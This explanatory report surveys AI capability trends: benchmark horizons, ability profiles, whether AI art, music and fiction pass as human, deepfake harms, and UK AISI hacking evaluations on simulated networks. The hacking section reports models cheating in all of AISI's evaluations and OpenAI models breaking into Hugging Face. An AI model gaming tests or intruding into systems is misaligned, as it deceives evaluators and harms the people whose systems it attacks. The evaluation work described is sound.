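Progress in coding also pauses. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' coding index. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than the previous Sol, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about code.

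Mathematics scores have risen even faster on the available tests. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. Epoch had by then corrected the test and reduced it to 43 problems, so the first score is not strictly comparable with the other two, but errors in the original test can't explain most of the rise.

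The best systems now score near the maximum on the test, so developers have turned to research problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, which takes great care but does not require discovering the proof. The company also credits the model with solving two open problems in black hole physics.

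### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

Coding and mathematics could be exceptions. In July 2025 METR examined whether horizons were growing similarly in other fields. It used nine existing benchmarks for which models' scores were public and the time people took on the tasks could be estimated, and it ran no new experiments on most of them. The benchmarks included METR's own software tasks, competitive programming, mathematics contests, science questions, tests of computer use and data on Tesla's self-driving software.

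METR first estimated how long each task takes people, using whatever evidence it had. For OSWorld, it used the length of recorded demonstrations and increased every estimate to allow for people's failures. For a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics exam with 15 questions in three hours, it assumed that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest. For another mathematics test, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself.

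It then estimated models' horizons from their scores. When it had scores for single tasks, or separate scores for easy and hard ones, it could estimate both a model's horizon and how quickly success fell as tasks grew longer. When it had only an overall score, it assumed that success fell at the average rate on METR's own tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce that score.

When METR tried the shortcut on its own software tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original method's and always within a factor of two. The shortcut overstated growth on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test where success fell faster with task length than METR had assumed.

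The best models' horizons clustered at roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and were doubling every two to six months. On the mock AIME, they were doubling about every three months.

The two tests of computer use were OSWorld, where models work from images of the screen, and WebArena, where they use websites. In March 2025, models' time horizons on these tests were about 50 times shorter than in the other domains. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a lag of just under two years, consistent with METR's estimate.

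Some of this weakness may have been poor mouse control. OSWorld found that inaccurate clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. A model could choose the right action and still fail because it missed the button. But models also did poorly on WebArena, which gave them the text structure of each page, so clicking can't be the whole explanation.

Self-driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR used a different method for it and had data from only one company, so the exact figure is less reliable than the finding that the gap is large. No domain's growth was clearly slower than exponential.

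A weak ability can become useful within a couple of years if it improves as fast as AI systems' ability to use computers. A profile from a single date doesn't show whether it is improving that quickly or as slowly as self-driving.

The choice of benchmarks may have made progress look more uniform than it was, because people may tend to create tests for skills they expect models to improve at soon. METR pointed out that its benchmarks covered hardly any of the main skills in management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Some leaderboards left out the best models of their time.

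The comparison is best treated as a baseline for mid-2025. Computer use has improved since then. OpenAI's score on OSWorld 2.0 rose from 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% with GPT-6 Astra, while the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Those are the models' working times, however, and the scores can't be converted into horizons without human times for the same tasks. Most of METR's later horizon measurements cover software, machine learning and security. Naam thinks benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do at work and draws on newer data from inside OpenAI and Google, but these data also concern research and technical work.

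### One general ability or several?

The evidence suggests that AI abilities are partly correlated. A model's coding score therefore gives some indication of its other abilities, but no single score is enough to tell how dangerous the model is becoming.

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the abilities underlying AI systems' test scores. It compares having a profile of these abilities to knowing that an athlete can clear two metres in the high jump. This predicts the next jump much better than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights.

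The researchers collected 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. Two AI models rated, from 0 to 5, how much each question required various mental abilities. The researchers combined abilities that tended to be required by the same questions, leaving eight, including language, factual memory, planning and keeping track of objects. A statistical model used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how much of each ability it had.

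The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. All had similar profiles, with the highest ability in factual memory, language and social understanding, and the lowest in planning, reasoning about actions and keeping track of objects. Average ability varied less between systems (about 2.6 to 3.7) than between the eight abilities (0.29 to 5.59).

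The second range is less trustworthy than the first. Prunty and colleagues acknowledged that a demand of 4 on memory may not be as hard as a demand of 4 on planning. The distances between abilities therefore depend partly on how they wrote the scales. The systems correctly answered 59.0% of questions that needed factual memory and 56.8% of those that needed reasoning about actions. Nearly all the questions needed both, so the big gap between the two ability estimates (5.59 and 1.22) comes from the statistical model, and raw scores can't confirm it.

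The weakness with objects has more support, because raw accuracy was also lowest there, at 45.8%. The method recovered the shape of the profiles well in a trial with 20 simulated systems, which shows that it works if its assumptions are right. Nobody has yet checked those assumptions on real tasks. Most of the six systems are also small or old by late-2026 standards.

A shared profile seems to conflict with the success of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses one number per model to predict its scores on many tests fairly well. Anthropic tracks its own models with a version of the index. According to thezvi, the company reported that progress now looks more like a lasting change of pace than the single jump it reported earlier.

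Both findings can hold. Suppose that a model's ability in some area has three parts:

ability = the model's overall level + the area's usual strength + a remainder

The usual strength in an area is the same for every model. For example, all models might be good at language and poor with physical objects. The remainder is specific to one model in one area. If the remainders are small, the models' overall levels are enough to predict which of two models will do better on almost any test, even though each is excellent in some areas and poor in others.

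The index also gives each test its own difficulty rating, which partly reflects how well models usually do on that kind of test. When all models are bad at reasoning about objects, tests of it are just rated as difficult. The index can therefore rank models well while leaving out the strengths and weaknesses they share, which matter most in a comparison with people.

The remainders are not always small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average ability was 0.32 higher than Gemini 3 Flash's. If the two models had differed only in overall level, Pro would have led by 0.32 in every area. Instead, Pro led by 1.88 in planning, and Flash was slightly ahead in combining and controlling information.

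The newest models also improve unevenly across capabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points on Artificial Analysis' overall index without improving on the company's coding index. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored similarly on robot control, at 27.6% and 29.8%. Fable 5.2 then scored more than twice as high, a far larger gain than it made in coding.

AI performance has a strong general component, along with separate abilities, at least across the models and tests researchers have compared. The general component need not reflect a single underlying skill, since a developer that gives a new model more computing power and better data may improve many skills at once.

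## How far have art, music and fiction come?

The word "creative" covers four achievements that need separate evidence: passing as human work, being preferred by people to human work, being original compared with what everyone else has already made, and staying coherent over the length of a novel. Success at one is poor evidence of success at the others. For example, a forger can paint a convincing Vermeer without having an original idea.

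Ordinary viewers, listeners and readers often mistake short AI pieces for human work. Whether they prefer the AI work depends on who is judging and how the model was prepared. The evidence for originality is weaker, and there is little evidence on whole novels.

### Pictures

By about 2022, viewers often couldn't tell photographs of real people from faces made by generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. They rated the artificial faces as more trustworthy, according to the review of earlier work in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026).

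By 2024, AI could make images that people couldn't reliably tell from human art. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) showed 201 people 40 images, half of them made by AI. The participants, including the most empathetic, did no better than chance at telling which were which. They also preferred the AI images, though a different selection of human art might have changed that.

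The blog Astral Codex Ten ran a much larger test in autumn 2024. It posted 50 pictures, 24 by humans and 26 by AI, and 11,123 people judged which were human. The median respondent got 60% right. The human works ranged from fifteenth-century panel paintings to modern digital illustration. People who make AI art submitted the AI pictures, so the test shows what skilled users can get from an image generator, which may be much better than its typical output.

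*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers to see how people's opinions of AI art related to the pictures they chose. Someone choosing a favourite at random would have picked an AI picture 52% of the time. The respondents most positive about AI art picked one 60% of the time, and the most negative 47%. Even people who disliked AI art as a category only slightly preferred human pictures when they weren't told which were which.

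Respondents also thought their own favourite picture was made by a human 76.6% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. People may assume a human made a picture because they like it, or they may like it more because they believe a human made it. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with these data.

People's ability to tell real photographs from AI-generated images varies widely between studies. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted real photographs from Midjourney images chosen for their difficulty and were right 54% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyzed the portrait experiment and found that people correctly identified about 85% of both the real and the artificial faces. They caught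 about 80% of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 89% of those from Google's Imagen 3. About two thirds said a painting-like look had helped them.

People can learn to spot a look like that. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 42% of AI images at first and 56% after seeing a few examples. A new image generator with a different look would presumably make this learning less useful, so the 85% figure may already be out of date. These experiments tested general audiences, not art directors or curators.

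### Video

AI-generated video became hard to recognise in 2025, when Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips of about ten seconds, half of them real, to 87 people who did not work with AI or video. The viewers judged 60% of the clips correctly overall, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

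Viewers did much better, at 79%, on clips in which a model had animated a still image. Animated stills may not be easier to detect in general, though, because a different model made these clips and Veo 3 may have been the better model. Viewers also mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI.

Two larger tests found similar accuracy. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and participants correctly identified 62.5% of the clips as real or generated. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) had three reviewers judge each of 17,850 videos and let them answer "uncertain". They were right in 60.3% of their judgements on generated videos and 71.9% on real ones.

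Viewers evidently still notice something, since 60% is better than guessing, but a forger doesn't need to fool everyone. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues were realistic about their own scores, expecting to get 62% right on average, but they overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too certain about individual clips were also more willing to share them, though this correlation doesn't establish that overconfidence makes people share videos.

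These tests measured only whether videos pass as real, not which clips people preferred. The clips were silent and ten seconds long, far short of a film.

### Music

An older music model, OpenAI's Jukebox (2020), was noticeably worse than human composers. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, 32 people heard 16 excerpts, half of them by Jukebox. They identified the source correctly 66% of the time, and rated the human music 3.83 for musicality on average, against 2.85 for Jukebox.

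By October 2025, 97% of people in a survey could not correctly tell which of three music tracks were made by AI and which by humans. Two were made by AI and one by humans. The streaming company Deezer (2025) commissioned the survey from the polling firm Ipsos, which tested 9,000 adults in eight countries.

Only 3% of respondents identified all three tracks correctly, whereas random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. If they were equally likely to be right about each track, they were right about 31% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The tracks therefore seem to have misled people, which is different from people being unable to hear a difference. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock music and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy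 Lucy. Three other songs might have produced a very different figure, and trained musicians might have done better than the general public.

There is less evidence that people prefer AI music. Deezer reported that fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of its daily uploads but only about 0.5% of its streams, and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. The share of streams understates demand somewhat, because Deezer removes AI tracks from its recommendations. Some AI acts find an audience. The Jerusalem Post reported that one, The Velvet Sundown, had about a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people discovered it was an AI act.

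### Poetry

Machine-written poetry passed as human long before ChatGPT. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a study of Czech poetry, describes earlier experiments. In 2017, Hopkins and Kiela used a small, older type of neural network, and readers attributed 53.8% of its poems to humans and 48.6% of the human poems to a machine. In a 2018 test of another early system, readers told human and machine poems apart with 53% accuracy. Those systems did not write great poetry, which suggests that fooling readers with a short poem is fairly easy.

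The best-known experiment is Porter and Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet, such as Shakespeare, Dickinson or Plath, and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they tended to mistake the AI poems for human ones.

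In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion and originality. Those who were told nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI ones. According to Nature Asia, people who were told that AI had written a poem rated it lower on 13 of the qualities than people who were told a human had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Porter and Machery suggested that readers liked the AI poems because they were more straightforward, and mistook this ease for a sign that a human had written them.

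The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with the readers' taste in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). But he knew which poems came from ChatGPT, and the second experiment shows how much that knowledge lowers people's ratings.

Blind tests with better-prepared readers are therefore more informative, and those readers have also struggled:

- For *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates each read three poems by established poets and three by a model. They called 54% of the human poems human, and 52% of the model's.
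- For *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry recognised 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones.
- For *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems and could not reliably tell which were AI's.

None of these readers was a leading poet or editor, and the samples are small. The readers judged authorship, and someone can mistake a machine's poem for a person's without thinking it is good.

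### Short fiction

The most careful comparison of expert and lay taste concerns prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers trained in leading American master's programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. The judges were 28 trained writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. They compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

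The researchers then repeated the comparison for 30 of the authors, each time using a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned (trained further) on that author's complete works, and the results reversed.

| How often judges chose the AI passage | Prompted AI: style | Prompted AI: quality | Fine-tuned AI: style | Fine-tuned AI: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 29% | about 27% | 74% | 58% |
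| General readers | about 51% | about 57% | 80% | 70% |

The fine-tuned figures are the researchers' own estimates, and the prompted ones follow from their odds ratios by the same conversion.

Trained writers strongly disliked the passages AI produced from prompting alone, partly because they were full of clichés, while general readers slightly preferred them for quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. Pangram, a commercial detection program, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning seems to have removed the quirks that made the writing detectable.

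Trained writers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, trained writers scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted passages and general readers scored 0.08. Most of the general readers' votes went to AI, but these readers hardly shared a standard for judging quality.

The models in this experiment are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do better with prompting alone. *Fabula* (2026), a study of AI tools for writers, notes that models' writing seems to be improving. It also lists writers' complaints about earlier models: repetition, clichés, too little subtext and predictable, moralising endings.

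### Long fiction

Writing 450 good words doesn't show that a model can write a good novel. A novelist has to remember which characters know what, plant details that matter 200 pages later and keep the plot moving. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could not yet do this automatically over thousands of words, but thought it was only a matter of time before they could.

At first, models had trouble even reaching the required length. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested fairly old models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most matched the requested length reasonably well up to about 10,000 tokens but fell short of longer targets. One small model built for long texts reached targets of up to 100,000 tokens.

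Length is now less of a problem than quality. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, built software that tracks the state of a story while a model writes it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they produced stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, the longest of which were the length of a typical novel. Neither consistency nor measured writing quality dropped noticeably as the stories grew. Still, they described full-length novels as a challenge for language models, and a story without contradictions can be dull.

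Measuring the quality of long stories is hard, since few people will read dozens of machine-written novels for an experiment. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) reports scores above 4 out of 5 for relevance, coherence, fluency and diversity in AI books that averaged 49,000 words. But the assessors rated only ten books, and they agreed with each other very little. They also judged each book from five sampled passages, so they could have missed a plot that stopped making sense between them.

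Researchers often save time by having another AI model judge the writing. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), an AI judge and human readers each scored 15 complete long stories on a 100-point scale. The AI judge's scores were 5.7 points higher on average. They correlated only moderately with the readers' scores overall (0.55), and least on style and creativity (0.38). If only an AI judge has measured an improvement in long fiction, part of it may therefore reflect a better match to AI judges' preferences.

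### Good one at a time, but alike

AI outputs can each be good but unoriginal when taken together. Suppose a hundred people each ask a model for a metaphor about time, and 80 of them get a river. Each person may be satisfied, because a river is a decent metaphor and they see only one. An editor who received all hundred would think the writers had copied each other.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a single model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average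 ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that these numbers lacked a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so the shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. In new tests on 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time included a river, though the models also produced many rarer ideas, such as a pickpocket and a glacier. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

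They also pointed out that the original study had no human answers to compare with, so people might all write about rivers too. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, had made this comparison using standard creativity tests. They found that models' answers were much more similar to each other than people's were, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. Their result is therefore better evidence than the original study that models' answers are unusually similar.

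The problem of models giving similar answers may be getting worse. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. One task was to think of original uses for ordinary objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. On this task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

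The researchers called this analysis preliminary. They did not control for answer length, and if newer models all write longer lists in the same format, the lists could look more alike even if the ideas were just as varied. But there is no sign in these data that models have become more different from each other as their coding and mathematics have improved.

### Ideas for stories and ideas for science

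Scientists need originality too, and a model that is good at coming up with unusual ideas in general might also be good at scientific ones. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 versions of 19 models. The researchers wrote 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force of nature. For each question, a model gave one idea after another until an idea was too similar to its earlier ones or did not make enough sense. Its score was the number of ideas it had produced by then. An existing test, AidanBench, measures general creativity in the same way.

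The general and scientific scores had a correlation of 0.76, so models with many general ideas usually had many scientific ones. But roughly 40% of the variation in one score was not explained by the other, and the rankings differed. OpenAI's models improved strongly in general creativity while their scientific scores levelled off. Anthropic's models did better in science than their general scores would suggest. Extended reasoning helped a great deal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18 ideas per question without it and 31 to 35 with it.

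This fits the pattern in other capabilities, where a general component exists alongside separate strengths, but it is weaker evidence about creativity itself. The test gives higher scores for more ideas, an older AI model judged them, and an idea needed only 15 points out of 100 for coherence to count. A scientist would usually prefer one idea that works to 35 different ones. The tested models were also old by late 2026.

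### Does AI already match paid creative work?

One view is that AI already matches most of the creative work people are paid for. Much of that work is short and made to order, such as product descriptions, stock pictures and background music, and buyers don't need it to be exceptional. Chakrabarty and colleagues argued that if AI can compete with elite young writers, average writers are probably in more danger. They put the median cost of fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words at $81, which is 99.7% less than their trained writers would charge for a manuscript of that length. That figure excludes the human work needed to turn raw output into a publishable book, which could be most of the job.

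The opposing view is that judges in these experiments mistake polish for creativity. Readers seem to have preferred the AI poems because they were easy to understand, which supports this view, as does general readers' low agreement about prose. Each judge also sees only a few works, so none of them penalises an image, such as a river, for recurring across many works.

Polish can't explain everything, because trained writers, who disliked the smooth prose of prompted models, still preferred the fine-tuned model's passages 58% of the time. They also agreed with each other more about those passages (0.67) than about the prompted ones. The experiment is good evidence that AI can match skilled professionals in a short passage in an existing style. But since the model was imitating authors who had already invented their styles, it provides no evidence that the model could have invented one itself.

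None of these experiments included a paying client. For paid work, the first position is probably right about short pieces where the client knows what they want and will accept something familiar. It is still a guess for work that takes months, goes through several rounds of client changes or has to differ from what competitors are producing.

### Forged images, cloned voices and sexual imagery

Some creative skills cause harm directly, and they did so years before AI could hack on its own. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted nonconsensual pornographic videos in which software had put famous actresses' faces on other women's bodies. Within months, free programs let others do the same. In 2019, the company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic.

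In March 2019 criminals used a cloned voice to imitate a chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy company to transfer €220,000, the Wall Street Journal reported. By March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was warning families about callers who cloned a relative's voice and pretended to need money urgently. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

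Forged news pictures had visible effects slightly later. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and American share prices dipped briefly before officials denied the story.

These dates come from individual cases, so the true start dates may be earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms remain limited.

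The early harms were possible before models could pass for human under close inspection. The first deepfakes were often visibly flawed but could still humiliate the women in them, and a frightened parent on the phone is not listening for flaws in a cloned voice. The person causing the harm needed only some pictures or recordings of the victim and a way to reach an audience, so little else had to be developed first. By contrast, hacking a well-defended company requires a long series of correct steps, any of which can fail. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than eight years after the first deepfakes appeared.

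## How fast has the ability to hack grown?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since late 2023, and its results are the main public record of how quickly those skills have grown. At first, the best models failed at most tasks meant for apprentices. By December 2026, two models had broken into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. The record of real attacks is shorter and much less orderly than these test results.

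### From apprentice tasks to expert ones

In AISI's simplest hacking tests, which it calls narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a human would typically need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists four levels of experience: a technical background but little security knowledge, one to three years in security (apprentice), three to ten years (practitioner), and more than ten years (expert).

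In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. The best models' success rate was just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete even one expert task. Digital Today reported that by the end of April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest narrow tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished one task in under 11 minutes that AISI thought might take a human specialist about 12 hours.

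The gap between those two models means little, because only eight of the 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time are at expert level. But the rise from hardly any success to about 70% is too large for the small number of expert tasks to explain.

These scores also depend on how a model is set up. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's tools and instructions, and its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The model then needed only about 13% as many tokens to succeed on a quarter of the tasks as it did with an ordinary set-up.

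### How quickly the time horizon doubled

AISI also uses METR's method to estimate time horizons for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. A horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

The two estimates differ because they cover different periods, not because growth suddenly accelerated over that winter. The eight-month trend goes back to early 2023, when models could handle only tasks that took an expert less than ten minutes. The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Growth since then has been faster than the longer trend suggested.

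*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how AISI calculated the newer figure. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then gave each model 2.5 million tokens per task and calculated the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

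Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell by how much because even its longest tasks were too easy for them. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. AISI left open whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

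The token limit probably makes growth look slower than it is. AISI found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a fixed limit holds back the newest models most. Cheating could make growth look faster than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

These figures allow one of the few fair comparisons between how fast a dangerous capability and an ordinary one have grown. AISI applied the same 80% standard to METR's results for software tasks since late 2024 and got a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI's doubling time for hacking ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, depending on which single model it leaves out. So up to February 2026, hacking ability was growing about as fast as general software skill. This is unsurprising, since much of hacking is reading and writing code.

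Hacking ability may have started to grow faster than software ability in spring 2026. Adding Mythos Preview to the software data shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months, while the same model was far above AISI's hacking trend. But by then both organisations' tasks were too easy for the best models, so this evidence is weak.

### Attacks on simulated networks

To break into a company, an attacker has to explore the network, move between machines and remember what worked. AISI originally adapted public "capture the flag" contests, in which players exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these contests were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where attacks can do no damage.

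Models struggled on these ranges at first. AISI tested models separately on each of the first three stages of an early nine-stage range. They completed the easiest stage increasingly often, but rarely completed either of the other two.

The three ranges with the most important results since then are:

| Range | Simulated target | Planted route? | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Yes | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 runs; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
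| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system; 7 steps | Yes | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs |
| Zero Energy | Company network with strong protections | No | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs |

The Last Ones has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first to complete Cooling Tower. Hacking ability can therefore rise noticeably without a company announcing a new model.

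A small gain in skill can produce a much larger jump in results on a range. Suppose that an attack has 32 steps, that each has the same chance of success, and that one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish only about 3% of its runs. To finish 30% of runs it needs to succeed at 96.3% of steps, and to finish 60% it needs 98.4%. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 to 6 runs out of 10 could therefore reflect a gain of about two percentage points per step. In real runs, a model can retry after a failure, and some steps are much harder than others, but small gains per step still add up over a long attack.

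### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had a weakness that its designers planted for models to find, but nobody has arranged the weaknesses in real networks so that an attack can succeed. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps, and deliberately planted no route to the target. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026).

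The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists the range's protections, including a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic security software. AISI told the model to obtain the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and gave it no hints.

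AISI had expected no publicly released model to succeed in 2026. Two did, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

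A model that succeeds twelve times in a row may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of such a streak. Even 78% would be very high for a network with no known way in. The median cost works out to about $11 an hour.

How the models worked may matter more than how often they succeeded. They formed hypotheses about the protected systems, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. It is less plausible that these models succeeded by recognising a familiar pattern, as a model perhaps could in a range with a planted weakness. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both models at Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels.

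The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not describe the versions that the public can use. The network had no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network also had no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on.

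The most serious flaw was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without any login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, stressed the difference between breaking into an organisation and starting inside it. AISI acknowledged that the models had begun from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol did not. AISI plans to correct the error and test models from both inside and outside the network.

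AISI regards the test results as the minimum the models can do, and expects that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

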